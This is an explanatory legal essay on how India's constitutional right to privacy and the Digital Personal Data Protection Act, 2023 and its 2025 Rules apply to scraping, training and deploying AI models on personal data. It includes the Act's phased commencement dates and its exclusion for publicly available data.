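# India's right to privacy and data protection law as limits on AI development

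## The ruling, the Act and the ways AI systems use personal data

Indian law protects personal data through a constitutional right and a statute. In August 2017, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, nine judges of the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. Parliament then passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act, or the Act), which sets rules for companies and public bodies that handle personal data. The government brought the first parts of the Act into force in November 2025 and has set May 2027 as the start date for most of the duties. Both the right and the Act matter to artificial intelligence because today's systems learn from huge collections of text, images and records, much of which is about identifiable people.

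The Act does not use the words "artificial intelligence", so whether a developer may train a model on Indians' data depends on how general terms such as "processing" and "purpose" apply to what developers do with that data.

### Where an AI system meets personal data

Building a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, usually starts with a crawl, in which software visits and copies billions of web pages. One of them might be a page where a clinic in Nagpur lists its doctors' names and mobile numbers. The developer then trains the model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the collected text well. The finished model runs without the clinic's page, but it may still be able to reproduce one of the phone numbers exactly, which researchers call memorisation.

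Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A bank might fine-tune a model on its customers' old support chats to improve its help desk. Once the system is running, its users supply more data. If a woman pastes her brother's blood test into a chatbot, the company that runs it now holds health data about a man who has never used it. Organisations also use models to make decisions about people. A lender might score a loan applicant, or a welfare department's software might mark a ration card as a duplicate and cut off the family's grain ration.

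A rule that suits one of these steps can work badly for the next. The bank can ask its customers for consent, but the company that crawled the clinic's page has no dealings with the doctors.

### The Act's terms

Section 2 of the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), defines personal data as any data about a person who can be identified from the data itself or "in relation to" it. A photograph of a face or a recording of a voice counts, even without a name, if someone can work out whose it is. False data seems to count too. The definition of "data" includes opinions as well as facts, and section 12 gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make little sense if the Act excluded false data. On that reading, a criminal record that a chatbot invents for a real person is personal data about that person. The Act covers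 only digital data, including scanned paper records.

Processing means a "wholly or partly automated operation", or a set of them, on digital personal data. The definition's examples include collection, storage, indexing, sharing and erasure. Training is not listed, but the list is open-ended, and a developer who trains on a file has in any case collected, stored and used it.

The data principal is the person the data is about. If that person is a child, meaning anyone under eighteen, the term also includes the parents. The data fiduciary is whoever decides, alone or with others, the purpose and means of processing, and a data processor processes data on a fiduciary's behalf. If a bank hires an AI company to run its help desk, the bank is the data fiduciary and the AI company is a data processor. Under section 8(1) of the Act, the bank is responsible for the work of both. If the AI company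 also keeps the chats to improve its own models, it has chosen a purpose of its own, so by that definition it is also a data fiduciary, at least for that use.

The government can also designate a company as a significant data fiduciary, on grounds such as the volume and sensitivity of the data it processes. The company must then appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor, and carry out regular impact assessments. Under rule 13(3) of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) (the Rules), it must also check that its technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This is about the closest the Rules' duties for private companies come to addressing AI.

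The basic rule in section 4 is that personal data may be processed only with the data principal's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7. Some publicly available data falls outside the Act. A foreign laboratory comes under the Act if it processes data abroad "in connection with any activity related to offering of goods or services" to people in India. This wording plainly covers a foreign chatbot that answers an Indian user's prompts. It may also cover the earlier training of the chatbot's model, but nobody has ruled on that point.

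The Data Protection Board of India decides complaints. A data principal must use the company's grievance procedure before going to the Board, which can summon witnesses, inspect documents, issue binding directions and impose penalties. Appeals go to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal. The Act describes the Board as independent, but the central government appoints its chairperson and members for renewable two-year terms.

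The largest penalty, up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), is for failing to take reasonable security precautions. A developer that trained on personal data without consent or a legitimate use would fall under the schedule's last entry, which covers breaches of "any other provision" and is capped at ₹50 crore, a modest sum for a large AI company. The Board's power to issue directions could matter more, if it includes ordering a company to stop using the data.

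### From the ruling to the Rules

The government started work on a statute before the judges ruled. At the end of July 2017, it set up a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, which delivered its report and a draft law in July 2018. In December 2019 the government introduced a Personal Data Protection Bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, which referred it to a joint committee of both houses. According to the accounting firm EY (2025), the joint committee issued its report, with a new version of the text, in December 2021.

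That version was not enacted either. The joint committee proposed 81 amendments to the 99-clause Bill and wanted the law to cover non-personal data as well. In August 2022 the government withdrew the Bill and promised a new one. It published a much shorter draft that November, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the law's basic structure was drafted before generative AI reached the general public. The Cabinet approved a revised Bill in July 2023, Parliament passed it in early August, and it became law on 11 August 2023 with 44 sections.

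The Act was to start on a date notified by the government, but two years after it passed, the government had not notified one, as the Delhi High Court (2025) noted in an order of 17 September 2025. The ministry had published draft Rules in January 2025 and received 6,915 comments on them, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a government backgrounder. The final Rules came out in November 2025, together with the notification that starts the Act in three phases.

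### What is in force in December 2026

The commencement notification is G.S.R. 843(E). Its text, which a private site reproduces as DPDP Wiki's *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), and rule 1 of the Rules produce this schedule:

| Start | Sections of the Act | Rules | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1(2), 2, 18–26, 35, 38–43, 44(1) and (3) | 1, 2, 17–21 | Definitions, creation of the Board, rule-making powers, a change to the Right to Information Act |
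| November 2026 | 6(9), 27(1)(d) | 4 | Registration of consent managers |
| May 2027 | 3–5, 6(1)–(8) and (10), 7–17, the rest of 27, 28–34, 36, 37, 44(2) | 3, 5–16, 22, 23 | Scope, consent, rights, exemptions, inquiries, penalties, repeal of the older law |

A consent manager is a company through which people can give, review and withdraw their consent in one place. The second phase changes nothing for a developer unless it wants to become a consent manager. The third row covers everything a developer would ordinarily call data protection law, as well as the exemptions, which aren't needed until the duties take effect.

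Section 36 lets the central government demand information from any data fiduciary, but the government cannot yet use that power against an AI company. Under the commencement notification, sections 36 and 37 both start in the third phase. India Code's footnote on commencement mistakenly lists them in both the first phase and the third.

Official bodies also disagree about the exact day. India Code and Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* count from 13 November 2025. The Press Information Bureau says the government notified the Rules on 14 November. The Delhi government's table for its own departments, *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, puts the last phase on 14 May 2027, as does Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*.

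The notification is dated 13 November, but it sets commencement by "the date of publication of this notification in the Official Gazette". The Gazette is now published online, and each issue's serial number includes its upload date. PAI, an online catalogue of legislation, lists the Rules under the number CG-DL-E-14112025-267650, which indicates that they were uploaded on the 14th. In *Union of India v. G.S. Chatha Rice Mills* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a customs notification took effect only from the moment it appeared in the electronic Gazette. The 14th is therefore the better legal reading, which makes the three commencement dates 14 November 2025, 14 November 2026 and 14 May 2027.

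The ministry that administers the Act nevertheless gave 13 May 2027 as the start of the remaining provisions, in a statement that the news agency IANS carried on 14 November 2026 as *Personal data protection* (2026). A careful developer will be ready by that date and argue for the extra day only if necessary.

That statement is also the best evidence that the timetable still stands, a year into it. Two later instruments do not appear to have changed it. DPDP Wiki's *Corrigenda to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) reproduces a correction of 10 December 2025 whose only change to the commencement rule is to replace "of this Gazette" with "in the Official Gazette". According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), a 2026 order under the government's power to remove difficulties deals with consent for children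 and people with disabilities and with data audits. The government set the dates by notification and could move them by issuing another.

### The older law that applies until May 2027

The law firm Trilegal (2025) advises its clients that the regime under the Information Technology Act, 2000 continues until the third phase begins. This regime consists mainly of section 43A of that Act and the rules the government made under it in 2011, which deal with security practices and sensitive personal data. Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn* gives the same eighteen-month date for the end of both section 43A and the rules.

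Section 43A makes a company that handles sensitive personal data pay compensation if its negligent security causes wrongful loss or wrongful gain to anyone. The 2011 rules define sensitive data as passwords, financial details such as card numbers, health and medical records, sexual orientation, and biometrics. Information freely available in the public domain does not count as sensitive. A company needs written consent, which can be given by email, to collect sensitive data, and may use the data only for the purpose it was collected for. In August 2011 the government clarified that the rules bind companies and persons located in India.

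This regime places few limits on the AI uses in the examples above. It does not cover the crawl of the clinic's page, because names and phone numbers are not on the list, and the page is public in any case. The bank's chats contain account details that customers gave to get a problem solved, so training a model on them is arguably a new purpose that requires fresh consent. The brother with the blood test gets little help, because the 2011 rules require consent from the person who provides the information, in this case his sister. Section 43A does not apply to the welfare department, because it covers only bodies engaged in commercial or professional activities. The constitutional right is the main restraint on the department in December 2026.

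Unlike the DPDP Act, the older law lets a person who suffers loss claim compensation, under section 43A. An adjudicating officer hears claims of up to ₹5 crore. This right ends in May 2027, when section 44(2) of the DPDP Act removes section 43A. Penalties under the new Act go to the government's own account, the Consolidated Fund of India.

Storage counts as processing, so the Act's rules can apply to a data set that a developer assembles in 2026 and still holds when they take effect in May 2027. If people consented before the Act's commencement, section 5(2) lets the developer continue processing their data until they withdraw consent, provided it sends them a notice as soon as reasonably practicable. Under section 1(2), "commencement" here means the day section 5 takes effect, so consent given between now and then qualifies. The Act has no matching provision for data collected without consent.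 Unless an exclusion or exemption applies, the developer will need a legitimate use for that data as soon as the rules take effect, or will have to delete it.

### A Board without members

The Board has existed as a legal person since November 2025, but a year later it still had no chairperson or members. According to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026), the ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, giving applicants thirty days. It also reported that a ministry official said the appointments were still not final on 14 November.

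The Board's lack of members was already a problem in the summer. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, pointed to a growing body of case law in which courts referred litigants to the Board, and called it "Established In Law, Absent In Fact". The second phase has made the problem worse. IANS reports that the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, launched a portal for companies that want to register as consent managers, and that the Board will assess their applications. On 26 November, Verma (2026) asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was ready for them. Under section 23(2), the Board's acts cannot be challenged merely because of "any vacancy", but that protection would be hard to extend to a Board with no members.

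The Board's empty seats make no difference to AI developers yet, because its power to penalise a data fiduciary starts only in May 2027. The new duties will begin then even if no one has taken office. But only the Board can impose the Act's penalties, and section 39 bars civil courts from hearing any matter that the Act assigns to the Board. A developer that ignores the duties therefore runs little risk of a fine while the seats stay empty.

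## What the constitutional right to privacy protects, and against whom

Anyone in India can already ask a High Court or the Supreme Court to stop a government body from violating their constitutional right to privacy, whether or not the DPDP Act's provisions have taken effect. It is much less certain that they can ask these courts to stop a private company, and private companies build most large AI models.

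### What the nine judges decided

The case grew out of Aadhaar, the government's identity system, which gives each resident a number linked to their photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. When petitioners argued that Aadhaar violated their privacy, the government replied that the Constitution contained no such right, citing two old decisions. In *M.P. Sharma v. Satish Chandra* (1954), eight judges refused to read a privacy limit into the law on searches. In *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962), six judges struck down police night visits to the home of a man under surveillance, but four of them held that the Constitution did not guarantee privacy and let most of the other surveillance continue. A smaller bench cannot overrule a larger one, so the Supreme Court had to assemble nine judges to reconsider the 1954 decision.

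Justice S.A. Bobde, one of the nine, explained in his opinion why neither case settled the matter. The judges in *M.P. Sharma* only had to decide whether a search forced the accused to give evidence against themselves, and they did not consider whether privacy was part of the "personal liberty" that Article 21 of the Constitution protects. In his view, *Kharak Singh* contradicted itself, because the judges could not have struck down the night visits under Article 21 without accepting that the article protected some privacy.

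On 24 August 2017, all nine judges agreed that the Constitution protects a right to privacy. *An Analysis of Puttaswamy* (Bhandari et al., 2017) summarises their six opinions and joint order. The order overruled the two older decisions so far as they denied the right. It placed privacy within Article 21 and the other freedoms in Part III, the Constitution's chapter on fundamental rights, and approved the later cases that had recognised privacy. Several judges also overruled *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976), in which the Court had refused to hear petitions from people the government detained during the Emergency.

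As Bhandari et al. point out, a case is authority only for what it actually decides, so to find what binds later courts beyond the joint order, a reader has to look for agreement among the opinions. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud's opinion, known as the plurality, is the longest and the one that lawyers quote most, but he wrote for four of the nine judges. A point in it needs support from at least one more judge to have a majority.

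### Scattered data and public places

The judges gave most attention to informational privacy, a person's control over information about themselves. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul wrote that most information about individuals "can fall under the phrase 'none of your business'". People who hand over data for a service should know what it is for, be able to correct it, and be able to share information "for limited purposes alone". Training a model on old customer messages is hard to reconcile with that limit on purpose if the customers wrote them to get a refund.

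The plurality also recognised that a shopping record or a list of friends may reveal little by itself, but that such records together can show someone's health, politics and sexual preferences. Kaul observed that Uber knows where people go, Facebook knows who their friends are and Alibaba knows what they buy. Computers can find patterns in this data and new uses for it, and he warned that the resulting profiles could lead to discrimination by religion, ethnicity or caste. But he also wrote that some collection and processing of big data may be legitimate and proportionate even though it invades privacy.

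The plurality held that people keep their privacy in public places because it attaches to the person. Bobde proposed that courts decide whether someone is claiming privacy by looking for an intention to choose who is included and who is not. Two people whispering in a park show that intention, unlike a man with a loudspeaker. On this view, information can be private even if some other people have it. Kaul applied a similar idea to social media. If someone uses a site's settings to show a post to a certain audience, "all and sundry" have no right to access and use it.

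The Aadhaar judgment in 2018 narrowed the right somewhat. According to India Legal's *Aadhaar verdict*, a summary of the majority opinion, the judges held that Article 21 protects only matters in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. A lawyer for the State of Gujarat had asked for the same limit in 2017, but Justice Bobde left the scope of the right to later cases.

### The proportionality test

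The right is not absolute. A government body may interfere with privacy if it can satisfy the proportionality test. Suppose a state health department wants to train a model on hospital records to predict dengue outbreaks. A court that applied every version of the test together would go through six questions:

1. Does a law authorise the interference? The department would need a statute, or rules under one. A minister's decision would not be enough.
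2. Is the aim legitimate? Preventing disease clearly is.
3. Does the measure help to achieve the aim? If hospital records arrive too late to predict anything, the department fails here.
4. Would something less intrusive work equally well? Daily case counts for each district might do, in which case the department does not need individual records.
5. Is the harm to the patients out of proportion to the benefit?
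6. Are there procedural guarantees against abuse, such as limits on who can see the records and a way to complain?

Neither judgment sets out all six separately, which is why sources disagree about the number of steps.

| Requirement | Plurality (2017) | Kaul (2017) | Aadhaar majority (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised by law | Separate step | Separate step | Separate step |
| Legitimate aim | Separate step | Separate step, with "necessary in a democratic society" | Separate step, and again as the first part of proportionality |
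| Suitable means | Part of proportionality | Not spelled out | Part of proportionality |
| No less intrusive alternative | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Part of proportionality |
| Harm not excessive | Part of proportionality | Separate step | Part of proportionality |
| Procedural guarantees | Not listed | Separate step | Not listed |

The plurality's test therefore has three steps, and Kaul's has four. The Aadhaar majority kept the plurality's three steps but divided proportionality into four parts, so its test can be counted as having four parts, or five if the need for a law is included. The four-part version of proportionality comes from German constitutional law, as Lawful Legal notes, and the Supreme Court had already used it in *Modern Dental College v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2016).

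In an article on the DPDP Act, Kaur and Thakare treat "least intrusive means" as part of the 2017 test. The plurality's account of proportionality was looser, requiring only a rational link between aim and means and an encroachment no greater than the purpose justified. A claimant who wants a court to ask whether a ministry could have trained its model on less data should therefore rely on the 2018 judgment.

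The 2017 judges also disagreed on how strict the test should be. Justice J. Chelameswar would have required a "compelling" State interest for some claims. Bobde required at least a "fair, just and reasonable" procedure, along with the tests for any other fundamental right the measure affected. The requirements of a law, a legitimate aim and proportionality have a majority only because Kaul agreed with the plurality's four judges on them. Only Kaul listed procedural guarantees as a step in the test.

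Lawyers now treat those guarantees as established anyway. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026) reports that the petitioners in the pending challenge to the DPDP Act rely on a "five-pronged" test and a "necessary safeguards" limb. They cite the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Gujarat Mazdoor Sabha* for the safeguards limb.

### The test applied to Aadhaar

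Once the right was established, five judges decided the original dispute on 26 September 2018, upholding the Aadhaar Act by four to one. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three judges and Justice Ashok Bhushan broadly agreed in a separate opinion, according to SCC Online. Justice Chandrachud, who had written the plurality opinion a year earlier, dissented.

Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act lets the government demand Aadhaar from people who claim subsidies and other welfare benefits. The Supreme Court of India tested this requirement against the right to privacy in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018). According to the headnotes of the official report, the majority found that the requirement rested on a statute passed by Parliament and had a legitimate aim, which was to get benefits to the people entitled to them. It found no less restrictive measure that would work equally well.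 Finally, it weighed the claimants' privacy against their own rights to food, shelter and employment, and found that the scheme served their dignity overall.

The majority also rejected the claim that Aadhaar creates a surveillance state. It reasoned that when a ration shop checks someone's fingerprint, the central authority only answers yes or no, without learning the location or purpose. It added that information stays in separate "silos", which the law prohibits merging. A government body that assembled AI training data the way developers usually do, collecting as much as possible from as many sources as possible, could not rely on the same reasons.

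The majority struck down a power in the Aadhaar Act to disclose data for national security on the authority of a joint secretary, a fairly senior civil servant. It wanted a higher-ranking officer to make the decision, preferably with a judge. This is much the same as requiring procedural guarantees, although the majority did not list them as a step. It also struck down a definition that allowed the authority to keep metadata about identity checks, and it held that schools could not require Aadhaar for admission.

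The most important part for companies was section 57, which had let "any body corporate or person" use Aadhaar to identify someone "for any purpose", under a law or a contract. The majority held that a contract is not a law, so private use based on one failed at the first step. It also objected that the section would let companies exploit people's biometric data commercially. Banks and mobile operators could no longer use Aadhaar biometrics to verify customers, as The Washington Post's *India Supreme Court rules Aadhar constitutional but sets limits* reported. In 2019 Parliament amended the law to give banks and mobile operators a statutory basis for voluntary checks. The legislature can meet the objection that there is no law by passing one, but a court can then test the new law at the later steps.

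Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act. He thought the government had acted unconstitutionally by passing it as a Money Bill, a type of bill on taxing and spending that the upper house of Parliament cannot block. He also found that the system made surveillance possible and protected data poorly, and that the government had not shown that less intrusive means would fail.

The two sides also disagreed about errors. The majority accepted the authority's figure of 99.76% biometric accuracy and would not give up the programme over what it called the "unproven plea of exclusion of some". In a population of one billion, the remaining 0.24% is 2.4 million people. Chandrachud wrote that people's rights could not depend on "algorithms or probabilities". Both opinions applied a proportionality test, and much of their disagreement came from how much proof each side demanded from the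 government. The same is likely to be true when a court examines a government AI system.

### Whether scraping interferes with privacy

A person who wants to use the right against AI training must show that scraping interferes with privacy, that the right binds whoever did the scraping, and that no valid law justifies it.

A schoolteacher in Pune, posting under her own name, might ask a public forum about migraine tablets, share maps of her morning runs on another site, and argue about a municipal election on a third. If a crawler copies all three pages, her best privacy argument comes from the plurality's point about combining information. Each post reveals little, but together they show her health, routine and politics.

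The developer can reasonably answer that it has not put the three posts together. They sit among billions of pages that nobody has sorted by author, and the training process uses them to learn how people write. Bobde might also liken her posts to using a loudspeaker. The developer would also rely on the Aadhaar judgment to argue that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in a post that any stranger can read.

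That answer gets weaker once the model is in use. If someone types her name into a chatbot and it produces a paragraph about her migraines and her running route, the system has made the kind of picture that worried the plurality, whether her posts came from its training data or a live web search. The answer is also weak if she had limited the posts to friends and the crawler reached them through a leak or a fake account, because Kaul's remark about chosen audiences then applies directly.

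Kaul worried that information stays on the internet permanently, and he wrote that people are entitled to change and to leave their mistakes behind. Training a model on an opinion posted in 2012 can keep that opinion available after its author has deleted it. But Kaul accepted limits on any right to be forgotten, including for scientific research and statistics, and he listed anonymous data among the justifications for restricting privacy.

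Darugar and Rajkotwala argue in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act* that making information public may lower the expectation of confidentiality but does not end constitutional protection against disproportionate use. This seems a correct reading of the 2017 opinions. Even so, the teacher would find it difficult to challenge the copying itself, though she would have a much better case against a system that profiles her by name.

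### Whether the right binds a private developer

Most fundamental rights in India are rights against "the State", which Article 12 defines to include the central and state governments, the legislatures, and local and other authorities. Lawyers call these rights vertical and call rights against other private parties horizontal. A few of the Constitution's guarantees are plainly horizontal, such as the bans on untouchability and forced labour, which apply to everyone. Article 21 provides that nobody shall lose life or personal liberty "except according to procedure established by law". It does not mention the State, but courts have traditionally applied it to the State.

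The judges in the 2017 case discussed private companies a great deal without deciding whether the right binds them. Bobde gave the clearest account, writing that privacy is both a fundamental right and a common-law right, meaning one that judges have developed through ordinary cases. The two rights have the same content but differ in who owes the duty and which court enforces it. A person brings a constitutional claim against the State but sues a private party in an ordinary civil court. Bobde's formal conclusion, however, covers only interference by the State.

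Kaul used broader language, concluding that the right protects people from "both State, and non-State actors". He quoted an English judge, Lord Hoffmann, who saw no logical reason to give people less protection against a private individual than against the State. But Hoffmann was deciding a civil suit against a newspaper, the route Bobde described. Kaul himself wrote that enforcing claims against private parties "may require legislative intervention by the State". The plurality likewise named private companies as a danger and urged the government to create a data protection regime.

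In January 2023 a five-judge bench reached a very different result in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, where four of the judges held that a person can claim rights under Articles 19 and 21 against someone other than the State. The case, which raised general questions about free speech, began after a state minister publicly suggested that a complaint of gang rape near Bulandshahr was a political conspiracy. The majority noted that the Constitution addresses some fundamental rights to the State but does not limit others in this way. They also relied on earlier cases in which the Court had protected people against private parties.

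Justice B.V. Nagarathna disagreed. In her view, constitutional courts could not generally enforce these rights against private parties unless a statute recognised them, though people could still bring ordinary civil suits based on the same interests. This is close to Bobde's position.

*Kaushal Kishor* is the best authority available to a claimant. It binds the High Courts and smaller benches of the Supreme Court, and it does not conflict with the 2017 ruling, because the nine judges never decided the point. But relying on it in a case against an AI developer would be risky. The judges in *Kaushal Kishor* were not considering data or companies, and the majority did not explain when a private party violates Article 21 or how a court should test that party's conduct.

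The proportionality test is not much help against private companies, because it requires a law authorizing what the defendant did. A government body needs such a law to act, but a private company may do whatever the law does not forbid. If courts applied the section 57 reasoning directly to companies, a bank that processed its customers' data under an ordinary contract would violate the Constitution, since a contract is not a law. Courts are unlikely to accept that result, so they would have to devise another test for private defendants, perhaps one that weighs the person's privacy against the developer's own freedom of expression and trade. Kaul did write that courts must balance privacy against other fundamental rights.

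In practice, High Courts also usually refuse to issue constitutional orders against private companies that perform no public function. They prefer not to decide disputed facts, such as what a data set contains, without a trial.

The alternative is a civil suit for invasion of privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994). Indian courts have not settled what a claimant must prove. Kaul listed the four wrongs that American law traditionally recognises: intruding on someone's seclusion, using their name or likeness, publicising their private life, and placing them in a false light. These fit what AI systems produce better than how developers collect data. Copying the Pune teacher's public posts in bulk fits none of them well, but a chatbot that reveals someone's illness might publicise private life, a copy of an actor's voice uses a likeness, and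 an invented criminal record creates a false light.

Section 39 of the DPDP Act may also block some civil suits, because it bars civil courts from hearing matters within the Data Protection Board's power. If the data falls outside the Act, the Board has no power over it, and a civil suit should remain possible.

### The claim that the State must protect people from companies

A claimant can also sue the State for failing to protect her from the company. Kaur and Thakare read the 2017 ruling as requiring the State to enact and enforce an effective data protection law. The plurality only "commended" the matter to the government. Kaul wrote that the State "must ensure" that nobody uses people's information without their consent, but he was one judge of nine. The argument has more support in *Kaushal Kishor*, where the majority held that the State has a duty to protect people's rights under Article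 21 even when the threat comes from a private party.

A remedy is difficult to obtain because Indian courts do not order Parliament to pass laws. The Supreme Court has occasionally filled a gap in the law itself, most famously in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), when it issued rules against sexual harassment at work. Those rules bound private employers until Parliament legislated in 2013. A court could in theory issue similar rules for scraping.

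A claimant could more easily have asked the Court to write a code for AI training before August 2023, when Parliament passed the DPDP Act. Now the claimant has to argue that the Act is inadequate, for instance because its public-data exclusion is unconstitutional. If the Court agreed, it could strike down or narrow that exclusion. Writing a new code would be a much bigger step, and the Court would have little reason to take it a few months before the Act's main duties begin.

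### The same posts, scraped by a ministry and by a laboratory

Suppose farmers in Maharashtra write public posts about failed crops, unpaid loans and insurance claims, many under their own names. The agriculture ministry scrapes the posts to train a model that answers farmers' questions in Marathi, and a private laboratory in Bengaluru does the same.

The ministry is part of the State, so a farmer can go directly to the High Court. If the judges accept that the scraping interferes with his privacy, the ministry has to name the law that authorises it. A general power to run agricultural policy is unlikely to be enough. In a part of *Kharak Singh* that is still good law, the judges held that the internal regulations the police used to defend their surveillance were not "law", because they had no basis in a statute.

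The public-data exclusion would not help the ministry either, even after May 2027. It removes some data from the scope of the DPDP Act but does not give anyone the power to collect that data. Darugar and Rajkotwala also conclude that constitutional limits still apply to the State where the Act does not.

If Parliament did authorise the project, the ministry could easily show a legitimate aim and a useful data set, but necessity would be harder to show. The model needs to learn how farmers talk about pests and premiums, and it can probably learn that without their names and villages. If it would work equally well without those details, keeping them fails the necessity test. The balance would also change if officials later searched the posts for evidence against people with insurance claims.

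The laboratory copied the same posts about the farmer's debts, but it does not have to name a law that permits the copying. To challenge it, the farmer would have to persuade a court to extend *Kaushal Kishor* to data, or bring a civil suit over posts that he published himself. The 2011 rules do not help him because the posts are public. From May 2027, the public-data exclusion will probably keep the posts outside the Act too.

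Many projects are neither clearly public nor clearly private. An Indian Institute of Technology counts as the State because Parliament created it by statute, but a start-up owned by its professors does not. A government grant alone does not make a body part of the State. Since *Pradeep Kumar Biswas v. Indian Institute of Chemical Biology* (2002), courts have asked whether the government dominates the body's finances, functions and administration. If the ministry hires the laboratory to do the scraping, the farmer can still challenge the ministry, which cannot escape its duties by using a contractor.

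The position is less clear if the laboratory finishes the model before the ministry buys a licence. The farmer could challenge the ministry's use of the model. But the scraping was a private act at the time, and unless a court treats the purchase as adopting the scraping, the ministry will have obtained a model that it might not have been allowed to train itself.

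## Personal data that is already public

Section 3(c)(ii) of the Act, the public-data exclusion, would probably let the Bengaluru laboratory go on copying the farmers' posts after May 2027. Where the exclusion applies, a developer has none of the Act's duties, such as giving notice, asking for consent, correcting mistakes, erasing data or keeping it secure. But the exclusion covers less of the web than many lawyers assume, because it depends on who made the data public, and a web page often doesn't show who did.

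### The wording of section 3(c)(ii)

The Act, as published on India Code, does not apply to personal data "made or caused to be made publicly available" by the data principal or by anyone required by Indian law to publish the data.

The exclusion in section 3(c)(ii) applies however the data is used. It sets no condition about purpose, scale or time, so the Act does not apply to a company training a model on a blog post, just as it does not apply to a neighbour reading it. The preceding clause, by contrast, excludes data only when an individual processes it for a "personal or domestic purpose".

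A person has "made" data public if she posted it herself. "Caused to be made" must cover cases where she had someone else post it, such as when a singer has her agent put her birthday on a fan page. The Act defines neither "caused" nor "publicly available". A page that anyone can open plainly qualifies as publicly available, and a post limited to twenty friends does not. A post in a 40,000-member Telegram group that anyone may join is harder to classify.

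The first part of the exclusion covers only data that people make public about themselves, because it refers to the data principal "to whom such personal data relates". If a man blogs about his divorce, the Act still protects what the post reveals about his former wife, but not what it reveals about him. A child's parents also count as the data principal, so a mother who posts her son's school photograph arguably makes her own data public, and the photograph would then lose the Act's special protection for children's data. A court could avoid that result by holding that the photograph relates to the boy and not to her, which seems the better reading.

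The second part requires a legal duty to publish, not just permission or habit. A college that puts examination results online only because it always has cannot rely on it. A duty under foreign law, such as American securities law, does not count either. The duty must also cover the particular data published ("such personal data"). If the law requires a company to publish a director's name and it also publishes her home address, the Act still applies to the address.

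In Parliament's only illustration, X puts her personal data on social media while blogging her views, and the Act does not apply. This is an easy case because X deliberately published her own data. X could argue that the drafters had ordinary readers in mind, not companies that copy billions of pages. The developer could reply that neither the illustration nor the section contains such a limit, which is the stronger argument on the text.

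### How public data moved out of the law

Earlier drafts of India's data protection law would have regulated public data. *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* listed "processing of publicly available personal data" among the reasonable purposes for which a new regulator could allow processing without consent. The regulator first had to consider, among other things, whether the company could reasonably obtain consent, how the processing would affect people's rights and what people would reasonably expect. It then had to set safeguards and decide whether the company must notify people. Under clause 7, a notice had to name the source of any data not collected from the person it described. The 2018 draft had a similar scheme.

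The draft of November 2022 dropped the regulator's role. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Citizens' Data Security and Privacy* (2023) reprints the draft in full. Clause 8 deemed people to have consented to processing that was necessary "in public interest", and gave the processing of publicly available personal data as an example. Yet the draft defined public interest as a short list of aims, such as national security and public order, which a commercial chatbot would struggle to meet. The campaign group Access Now objected in its *Submission on India's draft Digital Data Protection Bill 2022* that if someone published another person's offline information online without that person's agreement, the law would deem them to have consented. Still, the clause removed only the need for actual consent. People kept their rights to correction and erasure, and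 companies kept their duties of accuracy and security.

The present exclusion appeared in the summer of 2023. The ministry told the parliamentary committee that it had revisited the draft after feedback, including 21,666 public comments, and that the Bill would no longer apply to data that people had published themselves or that others had published under a legal obligation. It gave no specific reason. The committee reported on 1 August, days before the Bill passed. The change attracted little notice. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, a briefing for legislators, analyses the State's exemptions, the Board's independence and the age of consent, but does not treat the exclusion as a key issue.

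| Text | Rule for public personal data | Duties that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft and 2019 Bill | A regulator could permit use without consent | The regulator's safeguards, notice unless waived, accuracy, deletion, individual rights |
| 2022 draft | Consent deemed if processing was necessary in the public interest | Accuracy, security, deletion, individual rights |
| 2023 Act | Outside the Act if published by the person or under a legal duty | None for excluded data, all of them for the rest |

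The final Act is looser than the earlier texts for some public personal data and can be stricter for the rest. The earlier provisions covered all publicly available personal data, whoever had published it. The Act exempts some of that data completely and leaves the rest under the ordinary rules, and the closed list of legitimate uses in section 7 does not include public data. Under the 2022 draft, a developer that wanted to train on a newspaper's report about a named trader could have relied on deemed consent if the training met the definition of public interest. Under the Act, the developer may need the trader's actual consent.

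### Hard cases

In that example, the trader did not publish the report of his arrest, and no law obliged the newspaper to print it. Neither part of the exclusion applies, even though the newspaper's website is public. If the trader gave an interview, he caused his own answers to be made public, but not the reporter's account of his debts.

Kaur and Thakare ask whether a person has "caused" publication when a friend tags her in a public photo, or when the public minutes of a local meeting list her as attending. They fear that companies will claim she has. In ordinary language, a wedding guest who appears in a friend's photo did not cause the friend to post it. If she asked him to post it, or approved a tag that placed it on her own public page, the company has a better argument that she did. On the narrower reading, a developer has to treat the same photograph in two ways, because the Act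 does not cover the data of the friend who posted a picture of himself but does cover the guest's.

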